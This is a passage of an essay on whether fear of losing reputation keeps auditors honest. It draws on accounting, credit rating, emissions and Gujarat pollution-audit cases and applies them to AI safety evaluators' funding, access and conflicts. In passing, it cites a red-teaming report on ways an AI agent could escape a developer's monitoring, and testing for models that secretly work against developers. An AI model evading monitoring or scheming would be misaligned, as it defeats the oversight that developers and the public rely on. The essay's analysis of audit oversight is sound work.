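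The example auditor stood to gain $1 million from a false report and had future rent worth $4.5 million. If exposure cost it 23% of that rent, in line with the 23% of clients that PwC's affiliates lost, it would lose about $1.03 million, and lying would pay unless the chance of discovery was above 97%. The old firm on its own lost a larger share, about 34% of the clients that Skinner and Srinivasan could classify, because some moved to Aarata. At that rate, the break-even chance of discovery is 65%. Both figures are far above the 28% break-even chance under an assumed loss of 80%. They probably overstate the problem somewhat, because larger clients were more likely to leave and because the figures exclude the closure that followed the next scandal.

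A scandal can also hurt auditors who had nothing to do with it. *Global Audit Firm Networks and Their Reputation Risk* reports that ChuoAoyama's failure lowered the share prices of American companies audited by PwC and by the other large firms. If honest auditors lose business because of that distrust, they have less left to lose.

### Why regulators keep large firms alive

Closing a large audit firm hurts many people who did nothing wrong. Its clients all need new auditors at once, and the remaining firms cannot quickly find enough staff who know those clients' books. Those firms also face less competition, and a threat to close another is less credible.

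Japan's regulator delayed ChuoAoyama's suspension until 1 July, when most companies had finished their annual accounts and shareholder meetings. It doubted whether every client could find a temporary auditor. In the years around the scandal, the largest firms audited more than 80% of listed companies and more than 90% of the market by company size. Japanese law required companies to have an auditor at all times, but 99 clients went without one for two months and then returned to ChuoAoyama, and the regulator apparently took no action. The accountants' professional body discouraged rivals from poaching the firm's clients.

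All this was sensible, but it also protected ChuoAoyama from much of the loss that exposure would otherwise have caused. DeAngelo argued that large audit firms are more trustworthy because they have more to lose. But a large firm's V deters it less if the authorities will not let the firm lose much of that V, and they have most reason to protect the firms with the largest V. Browser makers, by contrast, have cut off whole certificate authorities, the companies that vouch for websites' identities.

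PwC closed Misuzu before the regulator had to decide whether to. Misuzu's clients and staff moved to other firms in an orderly way, leaving only three large firms and the much smaller Aarata. In *Reputation of Low-Quality Big 4 and Non-Big 4 Auditors*, Murase, Numata and Takeda found that clients more concerned about their reputations had tended to leave Misuzu. But they found that auditors' sensitivity to reputation decreased after the collapse, as one might fear when there are fewer firms to choose from.

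### Credit rating agencies and the rise of Fitch

Before the financial crisis, credit rating agencies cited their reputations as the reason to trust them. In June 2007 an analyst reported that Standard & Poor's (S&P) claimed "reputation is more important than revenues". Moody's chief executive said much the same about his firm. Moody's revenue grew from $457 million in 1997 to $2.26 billion in 2007, and the industry's growth was concentrated in complex products such as mortgage securities.

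Distrust alone could not easily put these agencies out of business. Many pension funds and money-market funds may buy only bonds with a good enough rating, and how much capital banks and insurers must hold also depends on ratings. Only ratings from SEC-designated agencies count for regulatory purposes, and in 2008 three of those agencies had more than 90% of the market. A borrower might therefore need a rating from an agency that investors distrusted.

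Regulators and legislators had hoped that more competition would improve the quality of ratings. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) tested this on ordinary corporate bonds by comparing ratings from the two established agencies, Moody's and S&P, across industries and years as a third agency, Fitch, grew. In the median industry, Fitch's share of ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007, but it grew much faster in some industries than in others.

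As Fitch's share of an industry rose, the established agencies gave higher ratings there, and their ratings became worse at predicting what investors would pay for the bonds. S&P's ratings also became worse at predicting default. In industries where Fitch had a small share, companies that S&P rated as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies it rated as safe, compared with only 2.2 times where Fitch had a large share.

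Becker and Milbourn argue that the agencies had become less careful because competition had reduced the future rents that a good name could earn them. They do not think the agencies were deliberately deceiving anyone. They also tested several other explanations:

- Borrowers could have shopped around for the kindest rating, but Moody's and S&P rate essentially all such bonds in the US whether or not the borrower pays, so a borrower cannot hide a bad one.
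- Fitch could have grown fastest where defaults were hardest to predict. Yet ordinary accounting ratios predicted defaults just as well in those industries.
- Fitch's growth could have been a response to changes in ratings. To guard against this, Becker and Milbourn also used the market shares that one would have forecast from 1995 data alone, since those could not reflect later events.

These checks do not settle the matter, because Fitch did not choose its industries at random. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) re-examined the result with this problem in mind, so the result is best treated as disputed. It also does not cover mortgage securities, where Fitch was already strong early on and there was no comparable entry to study.

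Competition seems to have different effects in different markets. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* studied the ratings of governments between 2000 and 2016. Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ones after a fourth agency, DBRS, did. Becker and Milbourn mention a study of insurance companies in which a second rating agency improved the information in ratings, and another which found that competition helped among analysts who forecast share prices. Those analysts are paid indirectly by the investors who use the forecasts, and their short-term predictions soon prove right or wrong, whereas a bond may take 10 or 20 years to mature.

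### Vehicle emissions tests

At least the investors who rely on credit ratings want them to be accurate, but almost nobody involved in a vehicle emissions test wants an accurate result. The driver wants to pass, the garage wants the driver to come back for repairs, and the people who breathe the exhaust are not customers.

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 licensed stations in New York State between 2007 and 2010. It found that a driver who fails is 11% less likely to return to the same station the following year. The state fixes the price of a test, so stations cannot compete by charging less. Stations can earn far more from repairs and servicing than from a test, which cost $11 in most of the state. One popular model cost over $2,200 a year to repair and service, and about half of that was typically gross margin.

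One common way to cheat is to clear the fault codes from the car's computer just before the test. The car then has to be driven for a while before the computer can detect the fault again, and sensors that have not finished their checks show as "not ready". The rules allowed cars built up to 2000 to pass with two sensors not ready, but newer cars with only one, so the trick was easier on older cars.

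Each additional rival within 0.2 miles (about two city blocks) raised a station's pass rate by roughly 0.09 percentage points, after adjusting for the cars' age, mileage and model. Because 93% of cars passed anyway, that amounts to about one in every hundred cars that would otherwise have failed. The increase was larger for older cars, on which cheating was easier. Stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of police departments and utilities, did not become more lenient when they had more neighbours, because they had no customers to lose.

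New stations, which had few customers and poor odds of survival, were the most likely to respond to competition with leniency. In the terms of the previous section, they had a small V and a large G. Competition had little effect on the results of luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch stations.

But competition explains only a small part of the cheating. Earlier studies of an older kind of test, in California, Mexico and New York, estimated that 20% to 50% of the cars that should have failed had passed fraudulently. In 2010 New York carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover checks on its stations. These checks, along with consumer complaints, led it to revoke 66 licences and suspend 109, affecting roughly 1.5% of stations. If cheating was anywhere near as common as the older estimates suggest, penalties this rare probably did little to worry the other stations.

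### The fine on FTX's auditor

Prager Metis, a US accounting firm, audited the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The exchange collapsed in November 2022, after its founder took about $8 billion of customers' money to cover losses at Alameda Research, a hedge fund he also controlled. The SEC (2024) alleged that two of Prager's audit reports falsely claimed to follow professional standards. It said Prager had not properly assessed whether it was competent to audit FTX, and had failed to understand the risk in FTX's relationship with Alameda.

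Prager agreed to pay a $745,000 penalty over the FTX audits, without admitting or denying the findings. It paid another $1.2 million to settle a separate case about its independence in more than 200 other engagements. The firm's lawyer said Prager was also a victim of FTX's fraud, according to Digital Watch's *Former FTX auditor pays $1.95 million in SEC settlement*.

The SEC charged Prager with negligence, not with knowing that its reports were false. Still, the penalty gives an idea of what an auditor can expect to pay. The FTX penalty was less than 0.01% of the missing money, and it came more than two years after the SEC says Prager issued the second of the two reports. An auditor in the running example's position would have gained more from one false report than it would have lost in the fine. The settlement also restricted the new audit clients Prager could accept, which may cost a firm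 that hopes to grow more than the fine.

### Allegations of sham security compliance

Software companies often need to show business customers that they handle data safely. In the US they commonly use a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant gives an opinion on a company's security controls. Most customers want to see that a report exists but have little interest in studying it, so a start-up can be tempted to buy the quickest report available.

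In March 2026 an anonymous writer accused Delve, a start-up that sold automated help with compliance reports, of faking them. DeepDelver (2026) alleged in *Delve* that the company invented evidence, wrote the auditors' conclusions itself, and told clients they fully complied with standards when they had skipped major requirements. The auditing firms allegedly approved the reports without real checks. According to a summary by Analytics Drift, 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports were supposedly 99.8% identical, including their grammatical errors.

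Delve denied fabricating audit reports, and its chief executive called the allegations misleading. DevelopmentCorporate's *The Delve Whistleblower Files* (2026) reported that an employee then gave internal screenshots and videos to DeepDelver, an anonymous writer who claims to be a former customer. The allegations come mainly from DeepDelver and from leaked material that DeepDelver selected, so they do not prove that Delve or its auditors committed fraud.

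The business reaction was fast and is better documented. Sherry's *The Delve Scandal* reported that technology firms were distancing themselves from Delve. Y Combinator, the start-up programme that had helped launch it, did the same, and the investor Insight Partners appeared to delete posts about its investment, though it later restored the main one, according to TechDaily's *Controversy Surrounds Compliance Startup Delve*. Less than a year earlier, investors had valued Delve at $300 million.

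Even after Kanebo's auditors faced criminal charges, their firm kept nearly all its clients until the regulator stepped in. Delve, by contrast, began losing supporters over an anonymous blog post. One likely reason for the difference is that Delve's customers have to show their reports to their own customers, and a report that those customers don't take seriously is useless. Changing compliance software is also easier than changing the auditor of a large listed company. But fast punishment does not help much if discovery depends on luck. DeepDelver described becoming suspicious after receiving leaked data about Delve's clients. If the allegations are true, hundreds of near-identical reports had circulated without their readers noticing the similarity, since each reader would normally see only one or two.

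### Losing clients and fearing to lose them

Studies of scandals can show that exposed auditors lose clients, but they are badly suited to showing whether the fear of losing clients makes auditors more honest. They include only auditors whom that fear failed to deter, and leave out those who refused to sign a dishonest report because of it.

The histories of the two firms that closed are still discouraging. Andersen had already been penalized for its Waste Management audits when it destroyed the Enron documents. ChuoAoyama, or the larger of the two firms that merged to form it, had audited three other companies with accounting scandals between 1997 and 2000, and the Kanebo fraud ran from 1999 to 2003. Neither firm had yet lost enough to put its survival in doubt. The people at ChuoAoyama who lied also hid it from their colleagues, so the firm's fear for its reputation could have restrained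 them only by leading it to watch them more closely. PwC took drastic steps to protect its name, sending senior staff from abroad and then giving up a large part of its Japanese business, but only after the fraud had come out.

Testing whether the threat changes behaviour requires comparing similar auditors who face stronger and weaker threats. The studies of rating agencies and emissions stations come closer to this comparison. In both, certifiers were more lenient where they had more rivals, as predicted by Klein and Leffler's theory that future rents keep sellers honest. But more rivals also make it easier for a disappointed client to go elsewhere, which increases the gain from leniency. The emissions results fit that explanation at least as well, since stations were lenient mainly towards customers who might leave. The leniency of new stations doesn't distinguish between the two explanations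 either, because they had both less to lose than old stations and more need to attract customers.

The study of government ratings has more direct evidence that rating agencies respond to threats. It found that greater regulatory pressure weakened their tendency to inflate ratings to win market share, though this threat came from regulators rather than disappointed investors. A cleaner test would assign auditors to different rules at random and check their reports against the truth, as researchers did with pollution auditors in India.

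## What AI auditors stand to lose today

AI auditing has had no scandal on the scale of Enron or Kanebo, so nobody can count the clients an AI auditor lost after being exposed as dishonest. A rough estimate of the potential loss has to start from where these organisations get their income and how much of it a dishonest report would put at risk, although an honest report can put some of it at risk too.

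### The main auditors and their money

METR, the best-known of them, has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). But it is growing quickly. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions for all of 2024. The money comes from foundations, pooled charitable funds and individuals, plus a small contract with the European AI Office. METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones, but it uses a significant amount of free model access from the companies. It has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

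Apollo Research tests whether models secretly work against their developers. Under its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), the organisations it works for normally pay a market rate, which must not depend on the findings. In January 2026 Apollo became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. Apollo Research (2026) explained that a nonprofit would struggle to meet the growing demand. It announced a first round of investment, without giving the amount, and a new team that builds tools for monitoring AI agents. It wants its first customers to be companies at the frontier of building or using agents, some of which it audits. One of its three board seats belongs to a director who is independent of Apollo and its funders and is allowed to put the mission ahead of other considerations.

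Other auditors are more conventional businesses. Vals AI, a start-up that tests how well models do industry-specific work, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and raised $40 million in August, CNBC reports. Anthropic is bringing in staff from Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, and paying for them directly. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, is one of the four groups OpenAI chose in November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

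These sums are weak evidence of the size of the auditors' rent. METR's chief executive, posting online as elizabethbarnes, wrote that METR competes directly with AI developers for staff. Many of its researchers could probably earn at least as much at a developer, so their financial rent may be zero or negative. If they were exposed as dishonest, they would lose work they believe in and the respect of people who share that belief. That loss may matter a great deal to them, but an outsider can't put a figure on it.

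Goodfire's owners have far more money at stake. If the company is worth $5 billion and a scandal would reduce its value by 10%, they would lose $500 million. Any chance of discovery above 0.2% would then make the expected loss larger than the $1 million gain in the running example. But the gain would probably be much larger for such a firm, because the developers it examines are also likely buyers of its products.

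### Why access matters more than fees

If a developer stops giving METR access, METR loses no fee, but it can no longer do some of the work its donors fund. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that refusing payment doesn't settle whether an auditor is independent, because the auditor still has to wonder whether an unfavourable report will make its business "dry up".

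Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind the state's two new auditor laws, says auditors have told her much the same. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, she describes them as saying, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." She wondered what they were leaving unsaid to keep their access and contracts. Her account is second-hand and she named nobody, but it fits the terms on which auditors work.

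Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published its terms with OpenAI in unusual detail. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project for which OpenAI covers the computing costs but pays no fee. OpenAI approves the participating Transluce staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access. The two organisations intend to do a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details. Transluce will therefore probably write up its pilot without knowing how much access OpenAI will give it for the next assessment.

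Other auditors have different terms. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI will choose which employees Apollo can speak to, and that METR's assessment will be narrower than METR had proposed. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics say these terms fall well short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI CEO Sam Altman had promised in September. For example, none of the assessors can read the company's internal chat messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

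Anthropic has made a similar promise of employee-like access. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers with a flat no, partly because Anthropic could take away any authority METR has over it.

The deterrence condition is the same whether a client threatens to withdraw access or fees. The auditor resists if the client's share of its future rent, k, is no more than p·s. If METR's future depended equally on its five partners, k would be 20%, and with s at 0.8 the discovery probability, p, would have to be at least 25%. If half of METR's value to its donors came from work that needs no private access, such as tests of public models, k would fall to 10% and the required probability to 12.5%. An auditor that depended entirely on one developer would give in even if discovery were certain, because k would be 100% and p·s would be at most 80%.

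These figures assume that an auditor always loses access after a harsh report, which does not seem to be true. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) reported several ways for an AI agent to escape OpenAI's monitoring. Mowshowitz notes that by mid-November OpenAI had nonetheless agreed in principle to let METR assess its monitoring again. If a harsh report has only a 50% chance of getting METR shut out, the discovery probability needed in the five-partner case falls from 25% to 12.5%. Another METR report, on how much AI has sped up Anthropic's research, prompted calls for new regulation in November, and it is too soon to know whether METR will lose access because of it.

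Publicity makes it harder for a developer to retaliate against an auditor. Transluce says it will publish which of its requests OpenAI refused, so shutting Transluce out would be awkward for OpenAI. A developer could still punish an auditor quietly by offering it a narrower project next time and citing security.

### The OpenAI dismissals and the researchers' letter

Auditors also need a developer's employees to talk to them. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to third parties. CNBC reports that OpenAI disputed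 this description and said it was committed to bringing in external assessors and was finalising their contracts.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right about the dismissals. The fear that Balesni describes would weaken deterrence either way, because employees are among the few people who could notice that an auditor's report doesn't match what happened. Apollo's later agreement with OpenAI requires Apollo to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to others and can ask the company to confirm things they have learned informally.

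In September, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter asking that evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. They also suggested that companies give several groups of evaluators the same access as their own safety staff.

Transluce and Apollo have some control over what they publish about OpenAI. Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that exist only inside the company. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives an unredacted version. OpenAI cannot ask Apollo to redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable. An opinion piece in the Financial Express suggests that an independent reviewer with security expertise should decide what is too dangerous to publish, which would take that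 decision away from the developer.

Editorial control lets an auditor stop the developer from rewriting its report, but an auditor worried about being invited back may soften the report without being asked. Letting in several auditors would help more, since each would have to expect another to mention anything it left out. But it would also make each auditor easier to replace, and so more afraid of annoying the developer.

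### Shares, jobs and friendships

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) points out that many people with the skills to audit AI developers used to work for those developers. They may still own shares they cannot yet sell. For most audits, the resulting conflict of interest is probably small. If an auditor owns $3 million of shares and a harsh report would lower their price by 1%, an honest report would cost the auditor $30,000. A report that cut the price by 20% shortly before a stock-market listing would cost the same person $600,000. Apollo Research bars staff from evaluating a company in which they have a financial interest.

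Auditors' donors can also own shares in AI companies. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Redwood Research, a nonprofit that took part in an investigation of OpenAI, runs on a $36 million grant from the charitable funder Coefficient Giving. The next wave of this funding depends on AI companies going public. An audit report damaging enough to spoil a stock-market listing could therefore reduce the donations available to auditors, including the one that wrote it.

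Substack writer Kevin Bass alleged in September that METR's funding traces back to Anthropic shares once owned by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* repeated the claim without checking it. Moskovitz answered that the shares are entirely in his foundation and bring him no personal benefit. METR's published list of supporters, which is incomplete, names neither of the two funders Bass identified.

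Even if money did reach METR this way, its effect on METR's honesty would be unclear. Many donors give to AI safety because they think AI is dangerous, and an alarming report might impress them more than a reassuring one. An auditor that depends on them could be tempted to exaggerate the danger, which would be as dishonest as hiding a problem.

Jobs are probably a bigger temptation than shares. An evaluator who hopes to work for a developer has a reason to stay on good terms with it, and the option of a well-paid job elsewhere reduces what that person would lose if the auditing firm's reputation collapsed. People also move from developers to evaluators. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) gives the example of Page Hedley, a former OpenAI policy adviser who now runs the evaluation group Guidelight.

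OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists conflict disclosures and "cool off periods" among its protocols. If such a period made an evaluator wait two years before joining the company, the delay alone would reduce the job's present value by only 19%, at the running example's discount factor of 0.9. The wait would deter dishonesty more if a false report were likely to be discovered during it, or if the company would not hold the job open.

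The field is also small enough that most people in it know each other. That should make exposure more painful, since an evaluator caught lying would find few employers who hadn't heard about it. But friendships also make it harder to criticise a developer or accuse a colleague. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that some of those employees work from the same research centre as METR. Gyges argues that the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic.

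Auditors also have ties to each other. Bak-Coleman notes that a METR board member, formerly its chief operating officer, was also a founding adviser to Transluce. This isn't evidence that either organization has done anything wrong, but if one ever had to check the other's work, a relying party would reasonably want to know about the connection.

### Demand created by law

In July 2026, Illinois enacted SB 315, which will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. It is the first state law to require this, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The prospect of this work can give auditors more to lose well before 2028, because an auditor caught being dishonest in 2027 could miss out on it.

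Compulsory audits can also weaken the punishment for lying, since a developer that only wants to comply can use any auditor the law accepts. Suppose the law doubled the rent in the running example to $1 million a year, so that V was $9 million, but reduced the share lost on exposure from 80% to 30%. Exposure would cost $2.7 million instead of $3.6 million. The discovery probability needed to deter a $1 million lie would rise from 28% to 37%, so the auditor would be less trustworthy despite earning more. A rule that disqualified dishonest auditors could prevent this.

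People disagree about how legal requirements affect audit quality. Bauer-Kahan worries that companies will commission tests for show, and thinks strong legal requirements can prevent that. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy a law. Both could be right if the law sets a demanding minimum.

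### Who else could pay

Anthropic itself pays Faculty for now but says that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, also wants companies and governments to pool money for evaluators. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that each leading company could contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10–50 million by their estimate. A fund run by an independent nonprofit would then choose and pay the assessors. At Brundage and colleagues' estimated prices, even $10 million would buy at least 16 audits at AAL-1, the most basic assurance level.

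If developers pay auditors through a pooled fund, a developer can no longer threaten to take its fees elsewhere. A pool can also increase what an auditor loses if it is caught being dishonest, because an auditor dropped by the fund loses its paid work for every member company at once. But the fund could not always choose the lowest bid, because auditors would then earn no profit above the normal level and would have none to lose.

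Developers would still control access, which is already the main problem for METR and Transluce. Koivula and Tlaie therefore want a protected channel for assessors to report interference, with sanctions for companies that retaliate. They would also move assessors to a different company after a set period. Near the end of that period, the company would have little future work to offer or withhold.

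A compulsory levy, one of the options Brundage and colleagues list, would serve the same purpose as a voluntary pool, with less risk that companies stop paying when they dislike the results. This could matter a great deal to an auditor whose harsh findings annoyed the whole industry, because the members of a voluntary pool could all cut their contributions.

Koivula and Tlaie also hope that insurers will charge lower premiums to companies with credible audits. A developer that wanted the discount would need an auditor the insurer believed, so a discredited auditor would lose business. Koivula and Tlaie caution that AI risks may be too global and systemic for insurers to offer such discounts without strong liability laws. Insurers would have little reason to check an auditor's claims about a catastrophe too large for them to pay for.

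A regulator could also assign auditors to developers, perhaps at random, as reformers proposed for credit rating agencies. Developers could then not reward a lenient auditor or replace a harsh one. But they also could not leave an auditor they distrusted, so punishing it would depend entirely on the regulator's willingness to strike it off. Japan's handling of ChuoAoyama suggests that regulators may hesitate to do that.

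### The dispute over licensed verifiers

Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy nonprofit Fathom, wants governments to license AI auditors. Fathom's proposal, first published in June 2025, calls them independent verification organisations. They would test whether AI companies meet safety criteria, and government would set the outcomes companies must achieve. Freedman told CNBC that without government oversight, auditors could become dependent on the big developers for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff" to stay in their favour. Fathom helped draft a bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, that includes such organisations, and OpenAI has told one of the bill's sponsors that it supports that part.

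Keller Scholl, a policy researcher, thinks licensing won't fix the incentives. He writes in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that developers would choose whether to join Fathom's plan and would receive some protection from liability if they did. Because they would also choose their verifier, he expects verifiers to do the minimum that government requires and compete on speed and cost. Customers might not object, since most of the harm from a dangerous system could fall on other people. An earlier proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark would let verifiers impose penalties on developers. Scholl complains that Fathom's version leaves out this power, so a verifier could seriously sanction a developer only by giving up its own revenue from that client.

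Scholl's main precedent is the credit rating agencies, which also had government approval. He argues that lax ratings were in the agencies' interest because stricter ones would have lost them market share immediately, while the penalties for laxity came about a decade later and never threatened their survival.

Some of the conduct Scholl predicts would not be dishonest. A verifier that does the legal minimum cheaply, and says so, has not lied to anyone. Fear of exposure will not make it do more, so the remedy is to raise the legal minimum.

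The disagreement about dishonest reports is over how quickly the government would act. Suppose the auditor in the running example would lose its licence, and with it all $4.5 million of its future rent, if someone proved that it had lied. If the chance of discovery were 30% and punishment were immediate, its expected loss would be $1.35 million, enough to deter a lie worth $1 million to the auditor. If the punishment took ten years, as Scholl says it did for the rating agencies, the expected loss would fall to about $0.47 million. The threat of losing the licence deters the lie only if the government would revoke it within about three years.

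Scholl doubts that governments would revoke licences, since they have deliberately avoided putting large accounting firms out of business. Today's AI auditors are much smaller, so closing one would cause less disruption than closing ChuoAoyama did. But very few organisations can do this work, so a government that required annual audits might be reluctant to lose one.

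## How a dishonest audit is discovered and proved

The auditor in the running example gains $1 million from a false report and loses $3.6 million if exposed, so it stays honest only if the chance of discovery is at least 28%. For most AI audits today, that chance is probably much lower.

Five things have to happen for a dishonest audit to be discovered and proved in time to matter. Someone with access has to re-examine the audit, the evidence has to survive until then, and the examiner has to notice the problem. The examiner must then show that the auditor knew about it, and do so while the auditor still has something to lose. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chances of these are 20%, 80%, 70%, 50% and 90%. The chance that all five happen is then about 5%. Even if someone re-examined every audit, it would be only about 25%.

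Outsiders can rarely begin the process of exposing a dishonest audit. Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check* examined 61 claims from 12 AI developers' public documents and found that readers could verify only 21% of them from the information released alongside. An auditor's claims are harder still to check because they usually rest on private evidence. A serious incident might prompt a second look, but such incidents are rare. Developers also often replace their models within months, and few people have a reason to reopen the audit of a model that is no longer in use.

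### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence that re-examination can make auditors more honest comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment there with the state's pollution regulator, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to hire private auditors since 1996. An auditor visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the regulator. Plants and auditors told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200. Plants that reported a payment had paid 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000. At those prices, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported,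 even though they could lose their licences for filing false reports.

The researchers randomly chose 233 of the 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat for a reformed system in 2009 and 2010, and left the other 240 under the old rules. In the reformed system, they assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds of these back-checks but not which readings the colleges would repeat. In the second year, their pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

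Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at a sample of plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. This allowed the researchers to compare the two systems:

| Measure | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings just below the legal limit (75–100% of it), according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| The same, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |
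| Extra readings within the limit in audits compared with back-checks, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | About 5 points |
| Average understatement of pollution, in standard deviations | 0.30 | About 0.09 |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, while back-checks found that 59% did. The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, though auditors still reported suspiciously many readings just under the limit.

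About six months after the last audits, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the reformed system. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the authors' research network, puts the reduction at 28%. Part of the difference comes from a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules, and limiting their influence reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Most of the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. This fits how the regulator enforced the limits. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

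### Why no single part of the reform can take the credit

The researchers tested random assignment, central payment and back-checks together because they had too few plants to test each separately. They also doubted that some parts would work alone. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors known for leniency would attract clients even with back-checks. Without back-checks, a plant could bribe the auditor it was assigned. If the fee didn't cover the cost of the measurements, a randomly assigned auditor might still skip them.

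The package changed several parts of the deterrence condition at once. Random assignment and central payment reduced the gain from lying, because a plant could no longer reward a lenient auditor with more work. Back-checks made discovery more likely. The higher fee may have given auditors more to lose, although the researchers think the extra profit was small for most of them. The trial therefore can't show that a higher probability of discovery would be enough if AI developers still chose their own auditors.

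There is suggestive evidence on the separate effects of accuracy pay and back-checks. Reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began, although other changes at the start of the second year could have contributed. Auditors that had recently been back-checked also reported more accurately at plants under the old rules, perhaps because they realised that someone might check those reports too.

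Gujarat adopted much of the reform in 2015. The new rules require that auditors be assigned at random and that their work be double-checked, according to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*. Software assigns the auditors, so officials can't steer a plant towards a friendly auditor. Duflo and colleagues warn that the effects could fade in the long run if, for example, the people who double-check the audits began to collude with the auditors.

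Back-checks at Gujarat's rate would catch habitual liars much more easily than occasional ones. A Gujarat audit team could audit up to 15 plants a year. If it lied about all of them and each had a 20% chance of a back-check, the chance that at least one would be checked is 96%. If an AI auditor wrote a handful of reports a year and lied in one, the chance that the false report would be checked is only 20%.

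### Repeating an AI audit

Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" for AI, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the auditors of US listed companies. The new body would set standards, fine auditors for serious violations and withdraw their accreditation. One inspection method they suggest is to have a second auditor repeat the audit with equivalent access.

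The second auditor would need the same saved version of the model, the same documents and a description of the first auditor's methods. Ideally it would not see the first auditor's conclusions until it had reached its own. The oversight body would then investigate any differences between the two audits.

If the body could prove dishonesty in half of the false reports it checked, it would have to check about 56% of all reports to deter the example auditor. At the cheapest assurance level, repeating that many audits in full would add roughly $170,000–330,000 to the average cost of an audit. Repeating only the tests that matter most to the conclusion would be cheaper, but a dishonest auditor could then lie about the rest.

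A back-check can also fail because the second auditor has its own reasons to be lenient. It may hope to work for the same developer, or expect the first auditor to check its work next year. Random assignment and central payment would help here too. Developers may reasonably object that every repeated audit shows their secrets to another group of people.

Some conclusions are also harder to check than a pollution reading. A second team can re-run a test and compare the scores, but two honest experts can read the same evidence and disagree about whether the risk of a catastrophe is low.

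### Committing to a level of checking

An oversight body could announce in advance how much it will check, or wait for the reports and investigate those that look suspicious. In *Audit the Auditors*, Gao, Lu and Yang (2026) compare these two approaches in a formal model.

An auditor examines a project that is equally likely to be good or bad. It always passes a good project and catches a bad one with probability β, which it can raise by working harder. If it passes the project, an overseer can pay to verify the result and learns the truth with probability a. If the overseer finds that the project is bad, the auditor suffers a loss L. The auditor's best choice is

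β = a·L/(2k)

where k measures how costly effort is. The auditor therefore works harder when it expects more checking.

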